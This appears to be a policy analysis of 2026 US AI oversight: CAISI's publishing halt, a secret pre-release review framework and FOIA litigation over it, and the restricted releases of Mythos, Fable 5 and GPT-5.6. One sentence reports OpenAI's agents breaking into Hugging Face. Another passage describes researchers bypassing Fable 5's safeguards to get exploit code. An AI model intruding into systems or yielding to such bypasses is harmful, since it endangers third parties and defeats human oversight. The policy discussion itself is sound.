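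### The instruction to stop publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

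Chris Fall had succeeded Burns as director by 5 May, when NIST announced the new agreements. Later that month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described them. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on reviewing models with strong hacking abilities, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. According to the Journal's account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, this was a pause while the administration implemented the order, and CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological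 weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the two members of Congress who later wrote to the administration about the halt both cited its article. Their letters therefore add little independent confirmation.

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 report on 23 July, and an item on GLM-5.3 followed. The centre has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft advice about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something. The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

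The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the pause may have ended by July. Either way, no report on an American model followed. CAISI had stopped publishing them at least 18 months before the June instruction, so the pause made little difference that outsiders could see, and critics who blame it for the lack of such reports have the timing wrong. It may have stopped reports on American models that staff were preparing, but there is no public evidence of any.

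Fall resigned in July after about three months, which MeriTalk noted was the second change of leadership in that time. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. A White House official said the change was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

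Some critics told the Associated Press that they feared the centre's findings could be altered or played down to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money. The move looks unpromising for publication, because one of the two officials in charge would be Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt.

### Letters from Congress

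Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and the organisations that build tests. He also wanted American businesses to know about security flaws in Chinese models before adopting them.

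The headline of the press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), has no qualification, but the letter's phrase "to the extent possible" would let officials withhold any result they considered sensitive. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, and the published evaluations he cited as examples were both of DeepSeek models. The administration could therefore have met much of his request by publishing reports on Chinese models alone. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later, though nothing shows that his letter prompted it.

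Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had removed CAISI's directors, why CAISI had taken down documents about the testing agreements and why officials had blocked it from publishing reports. The letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is inconsistent about Fall's departure, calling it a resignation on the first page and describing Fall as "ousted" on the second.

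Khanna's main complaint was about censorship. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". He cited press reports that CAISI had stopped including such findings. NIST's summaries support him. They cover the abilities, safeguards and security of GLM-5.2 and the hacking skills of Kimi K3, but not political bias in either model. CAISI therefore appears to have withheld or dropped the one subject on which the plan specifically called for publication, even in its work on Chinese models.

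Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. When the Associated Press sent the White House questions about the centre in November, the White House replied with a general statement about American leadership and did not address the specifics. Neither Khanna nor Budd mentioned that CAISI had not published a report on an American model since 2024.

### What UK AISI publishes and keeps private

UK AISI has published hacking results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it ranked among the strongest models it had tested. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An earlier evaluation covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute named the models in both cases, whereas the joint report on Kimi K3 gives this kind of result as an average for unnamed American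 models.

UK AISI also publishes work on open-weight models. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. The comparison drew on internal tests from 2025, so UK AISI too withholds some results, at least for a time.

Other findings reach the public through system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. But developers can choose which findings to include and how to describe them, so readers can't tell how many other vulnerabilities the developer and UK AISI have kept private. UK AISI also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives them some leverage over what it publishes.

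Funding explains part of the difference between the two countries. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual funding at $10 million, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million this year, including a loan, and gives UK AISI nearly six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. These figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A small office may not have time to turn every test into a public report. But CAISI and UK AISI published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release, and a tight budget doesn't explain why CAISI focuses its public reports on Chinese models.

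The same system cards list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or may have reported some privately to the developers or other agencies.

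## The unpublished US review framework and the case for disclosure

The US government has a seven-page framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. The White House finished it by 1 August 2026 and showed it to a small group of AI companies, but has withheld all of it from a non-profit that sued for a copy. Outsiders can't see the test results in CAISI's unpublished reports. Without the framework, they also can't tell how the government treats the developers it reviews or who gets to use their models early.

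### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. Under the text published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role.

After the agencies build the hacking benchmark and set the threshold, the NSA's director consults other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, and then applies the threshold to individual models. Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it. But the order doesn't require the director to give reasons, and it provides no appeal.

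The government can access a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. Trusted partners also get early access, which is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that could get covered models.

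The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out in June that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have the model to themselves. If the government takes 30 days and the partners then have 60 days of exclusive use, the public waits 90 days. The order does not require the developer to ever release the model more widely.

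Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to block a release, but they can still use powers under other laws, such as export controls. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days couldn't rely on the order to sue.

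### What is classified and what is only withheld

The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

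Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with a White House briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models. Officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready for launch, and people from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

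During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. If so, a review could slow the developer's research as well as its sales, because developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent the request to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal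 authority. It also covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software security flaws that the administration launched in July under the same order.

The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order a full search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply the framework to several of them before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It accepted that the benchmark and the threshold were classified and did not ask for them.

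The Office of Science and Technology Policy made the first release within two weeks. It ran to 132 pages, with almost all the text blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Readers could learn little except that the office's head, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. It kept its requests for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both programmes. It asked for documents identifying the trusted partners instead of lists of participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement to produce key documents.

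On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld every record it had found. It sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. The table summarises the index as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Number | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
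|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 1 | 7 | National security, another law, privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 1 | 7 | Privilege |
| Messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 28 | 46 | National security, another law, confidential business information |
| Total | 30 | 60 | |

The entries add up to the reported 30 records and 60 pages. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals, but they come from the same letter. The 132 pages released in September don't contradict these totals, because that batch came from one agency before Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

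The index was more informative than the 132 pages. The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the rules. The only record the government cites for its legal authority is the May draft order, which includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. Either the agencies have no separate document that names a statute, or their search missed it. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

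Some of the government's grounds look stronger than others. The national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified, and that is hard to reconcile with how the White House described the framework in August. Officials may have classified it later, which federal rules have allowed under extra conditions, or the unnamed official may have been wrong. The "other law" is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and it isn't obvious why a set of procedures would count as such information.

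The government claims privilege for presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Protection for deliberation normally ends when officials adopt a policy, and the White House had called the framework complete. Confidentiality is also harder to defend for a document that officials have shown to outside companies. The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners, which it says came from developers' confidential customer lists. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

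### Who needs to know the rules

Protect Democracy argues that secret rules "disable the ordinary mechanisms of accountability" for Congress, the courts, the companies under review, the companies left out and the public. The argument is stronger for some of these groups than for others.

In September Congress had to decide whether to extend the 2015 act's legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. An administration official had said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, yet lawmakers had not seen its terms. Members were also drafting laws on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, said the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". If Congress stays uninformed, that is partly its own choice, because it can hold hearings,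 subpoena officials and refuse funding.

Courts can review a decision only if someone challenges it. In August a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully against Anthropic, including when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic could challenge that label because the government had openly applied it. A developer that delays a model after a private request has no written order to challenge, and a company missing from an unpublished list of trusted partners may not know that officials considered it.

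OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, so Protect Democracy overstates the problem when it says the companies under review "cannot know what is asked of them". These companies may still be unable to predict whether the NSA will designate a model they are training. That matters to a company planning a launch, but less than never having seen the rules would.

Companies left out have a stronger complaint. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench their models and let them shape the rules in their own interest. The signatories included both conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked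 for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

Open-weight developers may gain from avoiding a review that delays their closed competitors, or they may lose customers who prefer models that the government has examined. Companies that want early access are more clearly disadvantaged, because they don't know how to qualify. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman told companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The lack of published criteria therefore favours companies that can afford lobbyists and lawyers in Washington.

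The public can't check whether officials choose partners on merit. In an article for the Center for American Progress, which also signed the September letter, Adam Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Conner argues that it could happen without voters knowing.

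After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and outside evaluators each published a detailed analysis on 26 August. But Protect Democracy notes that independent safety researchers working on fixes can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments should review some frontier models before release and that parts of the review should stay secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

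| Question | What De Mooy wants | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of dangerous ability, the standard of evidence and the decision process | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability |
| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | Up to 30 days of government access; no stated limit on the partners-only period |
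| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria for eligibility | The developer and the government choose together |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of restriction and an appeal to another authority | Nothing in the order |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | No reporting requirement in the order |

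The White House could answer most of these questions without revealing any tests. An especially modest step would be to publish the yearly figures De Mooy calls for: the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcomes. These figures would show whether reviews usually take three days or thirty, and whether some developers wait longer than others.

De Mooy's proposal for automatic release carries more risk, because testers might find a serious danger on the 29th day and need longer to understand it. She would let the government continue a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave its reasons. This protects the developer from endless informal delay, but it only works if the government has a suitable legal power, which it may not have for a purely domestic release.

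### The case for secrecy

The administration hasn't published a full defence of its secrecy, but the legal grounds in the October letter and the design of the review suggest one, and parts of it are persuasive.

A published threshold could help America's adversaries. A foreign intelligence service would learn from it which abilities the NSA considers dangerous and, by implication, which attacks the agency thinks American networks can't withstand. Publishing the threshold could also help developers avoid review. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and review is required for any model that solves at least 30. A developer that knew this could train a model to solve only 29, release it without review and restore the missing skills in a later update.

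Naming the trusted partners could make them targets. If a criminal group knew that a small utility and a large bank both had early access to a powerful hacking model, it would probably try to steal the utility's access. Naming the partners would also reveal some of the developers' customers to their competitors.

The strongest reason for secrecy may be that it keeps developers cooperating. Under a voluntary system, a developer can decline to hand over an unreleased model, and is more likely to if it fears that its trade secrets or customer lists will become public. If even one leading developer stopped cooperating, officials might learn about a dangerous new ability at the same time as criminals did. On this view, it is better to keep findings private if publishing them would leave officials with information about only a few of the important models.

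These are good reasons to protect the benchmark, the partners' names and the developers' secrets, but much weaker reasons to keep the procedures secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that reviews end after 30 days, or that a rejected company can ask for reasons. Foreign developers never enter the review, so they have no need to plan around it, and the companies best placed to game the rules have already seen them.

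Past experience also gives reason to doubt that developers would stop cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving government testers access after CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published results naming their models. Developers who accept published scores would probably accept published procedures too, though they might object to the publication of more sensitive findings.

### A comparison with export controls

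De Mooy argues that the United States has solved a similar problem before. For decades the government has published technical limits in its export controls, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could check its product against the limits to see whether it needed a licence.

Chip export controls show how companies can design around published limits and how governments can respond. After the United States published limits on exports to China in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall within them. The government tightened the limits a year later. Companies could legally avoid the controls in the meantime, but because the rules were public, anyone could see the gap and argue about how to close it. If a secret threshold has a similar gap, only people inside the process can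 notice it.

A hacking threshold is harder to publish than a chip threshold. Engineers know a chip's speed from its design, but a model's hacking ability can be measured only after training, and test results depend on the tools and number of attempts that testers allow. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on something easier to measure, with classified tests for models that exceed it. Earlier federal rules set a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

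De Mooy acknowledges that a compute threshold is a crude screen. More efficient training lets a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, and additional training that uses little compute can give a model new skills without taking it over the threshold. Officials could supplement the threshold with a plain description of the abilities that concern them, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Developers would then have a fair idea of whether the framework covered their models, and the test questions would stay secret.

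Companies have to obey export controls, so these rules can't settle the question of cooperation. But they do show that a government can publish the scope of a security review while protecting its methods. Under the same approach, the benchmark would remain classified and officials could black out sensitive lines of the framework. The October letter went much further, claiming that no part of the seven pages was fit for release.

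### Whether it amounts to licensing

Critics from several political camps call the arrangement a licensing system. Conner bases this claim on what the government did in the weeks after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the system "de facto licensing".

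The White House rejects that description. It said in June that developers share their models voluntarily and that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about vague criteria for choosing models. Just Security adds that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no statute behind it. It also suggests that large developers might join willingly because a partnership with the government could lend them legitimacy and help keep competitors out.

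A normal licensing system legally requires permission, sets criteria for granting it, issues an official decision and penalizes anyone who goes ahead without approval. The US arrangement imposes no known legal duty to get permission. It has criteria, but they are secret, and the October index lists messages about partners that the government had cleared. No penalty for skipping review has been made public, but the use of export controls ten days after the order showed developers how much power the government could use against them.

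"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to OpenAI in June and early July, when it held back a finished product until the government agreed to a wider launch. It is less clear that the term fits the framework completed in August. Conner infers OpenAI's motives from the timing, and accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

The term also makes the system sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the system involuntary licensing but said that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify. Companies that have seen the framework may now know, but for everyone else the system is more accurately described as informal approval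 at officials' discretion.

The clearest test of the voluntary label would come if a leading developer released a covered model without offering it for review. If officials did nothing, the label would be much more believable. If they responded with export controls, section 3(c) would offer the developer little practical protection.

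## Three restricted releases in 2026 and their effect on competition

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic kept its strongest models from most customers twice, once by choice and once under a government order. OpenAI did the same once, at the government's request. All three restrictions began before the White House finished the review framework, so officials and companies were improvising.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
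|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic then cut off everyone | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Stated ground | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | National security, without details | Security concerns |
| Who had access | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | At first nobody; from 26 June, more than 100 US organisations could use Mythos 5 | About 20 organisations |
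| How long | From 7 April, with no general release planned | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5 | 26 June to 9 July |
| What became public | System card, some of the flaws found, names of 11 partners | Anthropic's account, and the order itself through Bloomberg | System card and test scores, but no partners' names |

### Anthropic's own restriction on Mythos

Anthropic said in April that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to let selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The company did not intend to make the model generally available, because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

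The 11 launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

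That way of choosing makes sense if the aim is to prevent the most damage, but it favours companies whose software is already widely used. A small security company competing with CrowdStrike would have had a weak claim to access, because few people depend on its code. The chosen organisations also shared up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and its 200 or so partners were at most one in a thousand of them.

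Anthropic published more about this restriction than anyone has about the other two. It described some of the flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many others it posted a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic knew of the flaw, without revealing it in the meantime. After nine weeks, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, Fable 5, with stronger safeguards. In October it replaced the partner scheme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

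### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of its security partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

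Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, reports that Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum. The 90-minute figure associated with the episode refers to that ultimatum, not to how long the shutdown took.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models, including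 much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because CAISI has published no report on either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this. Anthropic also privately showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Her view carries some weight, though Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

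Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, but also competes with it. In principle, a company in that position could use a safety report to get a competitor's product withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted this, and it stood to lose sales of Fable 5 on its own cloud. However, when nobody knows what standard of evidence the government applies, a single report from a competitor can have a very large effect.

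**The disputed legal basis.** Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

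The letter cited two legal provisions. One covers exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order, however, applied to foreign nationals from every country and identified no such purpose. The other provision lets agencies put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that provision covers the models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, the department still has to show that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

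Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Users of Fable 5 get answers but never see the model's parameters or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules also exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

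Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, because an answer that helps someone build or operate controlled hacking tools might itself count as controlled technology. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them, which is disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether it had the authority to impose them.

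On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's foreign security partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while the company discussed wider access with the government.

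Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and compute for government research. It also asked for the rules to become law and to apply equally to all frontier developers.

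### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, a day before Mythos 5 came back, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its release. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to be able to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model.

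OpenAI began the preview the next day with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Accounts differ slightly on how much say the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved customers case by case, using criteria that remained unclear. The second account fits better with the messages about trusted partners, beginning on 25 June, that are listed in the Protect Democracy lawsuit.

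OpenAI cooperated but objected to making this the usual procedure, because doing so would keep the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The company said it accepted a short-term restriction because that was the surest way to a wider release. It had good reason to cooperate, since the government had shut down its main competitor's best model two weeks earlier.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It published a system card and said the model had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in two web browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. The government has not published the tests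 behind its clearance.

Around 26 June, more than 100 organisations got access to Mythos 5 and about 20 got access to GPT-5.6. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as Anthropic's existing list of security partners; OpenAI had no such list for its new model. But without published criteria, a company given neither model couldn't tell whether it had failed a test, applied too late or never been considered.

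### Whether closed review favours the largest developers

Critics say the framework gives large developers an advantage, and their best evidence is the unequal access to its text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* cites Semafor's reporting that in August the White House previewed the finished text to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Developers that know the procedure can prepare their tests, reserve staff and plan a launch date, while others have to guess what it requires or pay a Washington law firm to do so.

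Review also costs money, and much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Anthropic has promised the government dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of compute, and is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of reports of ways to bypass its safeguards. If all this cost $50 million a year, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter rate, but 10 per cent for a developer with sales of $500 million. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging how serious such bypasses are. Other developers may join, but if the government adopts the scale, four of the largest companies in the industry will have written its first draft.

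The delays themselves, however, reduced sales at two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and no smaller developer is known to have had a release held up. Even a few weeks matter because a leading version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks of its launch period. Fable 5's absence lasted about a fifth of that time. Competitors also catch up while a finished model waits. If a follower is four months behind the leader's public releases, a 30-day review that applies only to the leader cuts that gap by a quarter.

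Open-weight developers could gain the most from this if, as reported, the framework does not cover their models. The review would then separate closed models from open ones more than large developers from small ones, and some large developers, such as Amazon, also publish open weights.

However, a large developer can survive a delay more easily than a new one. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8 and its other models. A new company with a single model would have had nothing to sell for 18 days, and its investors might have lost confidence. The threat of an order could therefore discourage a newcomer more than an actual order hurt Anthropic. This is speculation, because no newcomer has yet faced such an order.

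Secrecy and delay are separate problems, though critics sometimes conflate them. Secrecy favours the developers that have seen the rules, which are mostly the largest ones. Delay hurts whichever developer has the strongest closed model, usually one of the same companies. Publishing the framework would remove most of the effect of secrecy but wouldn't change the effect of delay. The available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

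The argument that restricted release favours big companies is stronger when applied to customers. Nearly all the partners Anthropic named in April were very large companies, although they also included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and the June expansion reached hospitals and utilities. A bank or security company could use months of early access to win contracts from competitors without it. Anthropic explained how it chose its partners, but the government has not explained how it approved organisations for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6.

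### Evidence on customers who switched

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned article based on OpenRouter traffic data, provides the most detailed figures on the withdrawal. The table shows the most relevant developers' shares of the text that customers sent to models.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
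| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

The data don't firmly support the article's conclusion that Z.ai's GLM models took most of the traffic share Anthropic lost. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong and cheap open-weight model, four days after the order, and it would have won customers even without the order. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic over the same two weeks, although its models remained available. The article's zeros for Z.ai can't be right, because its own daily figures put Z.ai's older model at nearly 2 per cent of traffic in early June.

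Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion at the end of June, when its best model was offline. That was still more than in the week before the launch, 2–8 June, when its share and the total imply about 4.6 trillion. Some customers probably left, or tried GLM-5.2 while they waited, but the figures don't show a mass departure.

Data on businesses show even less movement. The share of American businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent, while OpenAI's was flat, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Anthropic's share reached 43.5 per cent in July and 43.8 per cent in August. But Ramp's index counts paying businesses, not their spending, so it would miss most switching over a few weeks.

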